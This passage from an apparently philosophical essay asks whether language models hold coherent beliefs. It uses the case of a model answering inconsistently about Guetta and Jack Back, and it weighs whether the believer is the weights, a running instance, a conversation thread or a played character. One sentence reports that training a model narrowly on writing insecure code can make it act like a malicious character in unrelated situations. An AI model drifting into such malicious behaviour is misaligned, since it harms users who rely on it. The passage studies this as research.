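| a is not b, and neither is F | 1.80 | 1.33 |

The incoherent credences are less accurate in all six situations. A system that aims at truth therefore has a reason to avoid them even before it knows whether a is b. This criticism doesn't apply to Pierre, because his credences are coherent.

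Even if the standard applies to a model, it is hard to tell whether the model has failed to meet it. Unlike the world people learn from, a language model's training text contains many contradictions. If that text contains conflicting claims about Jack Back, conflicting answers may show that the model has learned it well. To distinguish such learning from irrationality, Hofweber and colleagues recommend training models on artificial text with a known amount of contradiction. In related experiments, a model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent its training text was.

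There may also be a difference between what a model has stored and what it is considering at the moment. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that a state is a belief only if its owner is obliged to revise it in response to strong contrary evidence, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't. A model can't change its own weights after training, so on Helton's premises two conflicting records in the weights would not be beliefs, and the model would not be obliged to reconcile them. Its activations can respond to evidence in a conversation, so a demand for coherence could apply to them. This is another reason to put both names in one prompt before judging the model. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a researcher's edit to a model isn't a rational change of mind, but that the model's beliefs should still be coherent afterwards.

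### Who holds the belief

Two people can hold opposite beliefs about Jack Back without either being incoherent. If a model's two conflicting answers come from different believers, they may not be incoherent either. Proposals for what the believer is include the weights, a running copy of the model and the character it plays.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to quasi-agents, which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix to leave open whether these states are genuine beliefs. He ties each quasi-agent to the memory of one conversation, not to a model or a piece of hardware.

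*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Chalmers rejects the weights as the believer, partly because they produce very different behavior in different contexts. Hardware isn't a good candidate either, since one conversation may move between computers and one chip may work on several conversations at once. This suggests that the believer is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computation happens. Chalmers instead prefers a thread, which can continue when the service switches models partway through the conversation.

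Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation in the right way, because he thinks the successive steps of a model share too little besides the transcript and similar weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more than the transcript. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 connections to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier tokens). They therefore favour the virtual instance over the thread, but also think two views that give characters a role are promising. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave like a malicious character in unrelated situations. Wilder asks whether such a model is a platform that simulates several agents, or one agent with beliefs of its own beneath the characters.

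Smolin and Wilder tested whether separate instances differ in what they believe. They had two models reason about each of 30 cases per domain in five different ways, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers that followed another, but not as well as they predicted answers that followed the same one. This supports attributing some different beliefs to different instances. If one instance's reasoning leads it to suspect Jamie and another's leads it to dismiss that suspicion, their disagreement is no more incoherent than one between two jurors.

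Dividing Pythia into instances doesn't resolve the conflict between its answers about Guetta and Jack Back in the same way. The researchers asked about the two names in separate prompts, so separate instances answered. But both instances had the same weights, and neither had learned anything about the man that the other hadn't. Each would probably have answered the other's prompt the same way. If those tendencies amount to beliefs, every instance has both, so each instance has conflicting beliefs.

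We have good reason to think there is a second believer when there is evidence for it apart from the conflict it is supposed to explain. For example, two instances may have read different documents, or a character's opinions may let us predict its answers on many other subjects. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whose test Beckmann and Butlin describe, look for entities whose behavior we can predict by attributing coherent and fairly simple beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. A believer that exists only when someone mentions Jack Back, and differs from the other believer only about his occupation, is too fine a division. If we allowed believers of that kind, we could explain away every contradiction in what a person says.

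In fiction, as with OLMo's diary, a model can make conflicting statements without contradicting itself, because it is speaking for characters. But if the Assistant tells a user that Guetta is a DJ, that Jack Back is Guetta and that Jack Back is not a DJ, it has contradicted itself, unless independent evidence shows that a second character was speaking.
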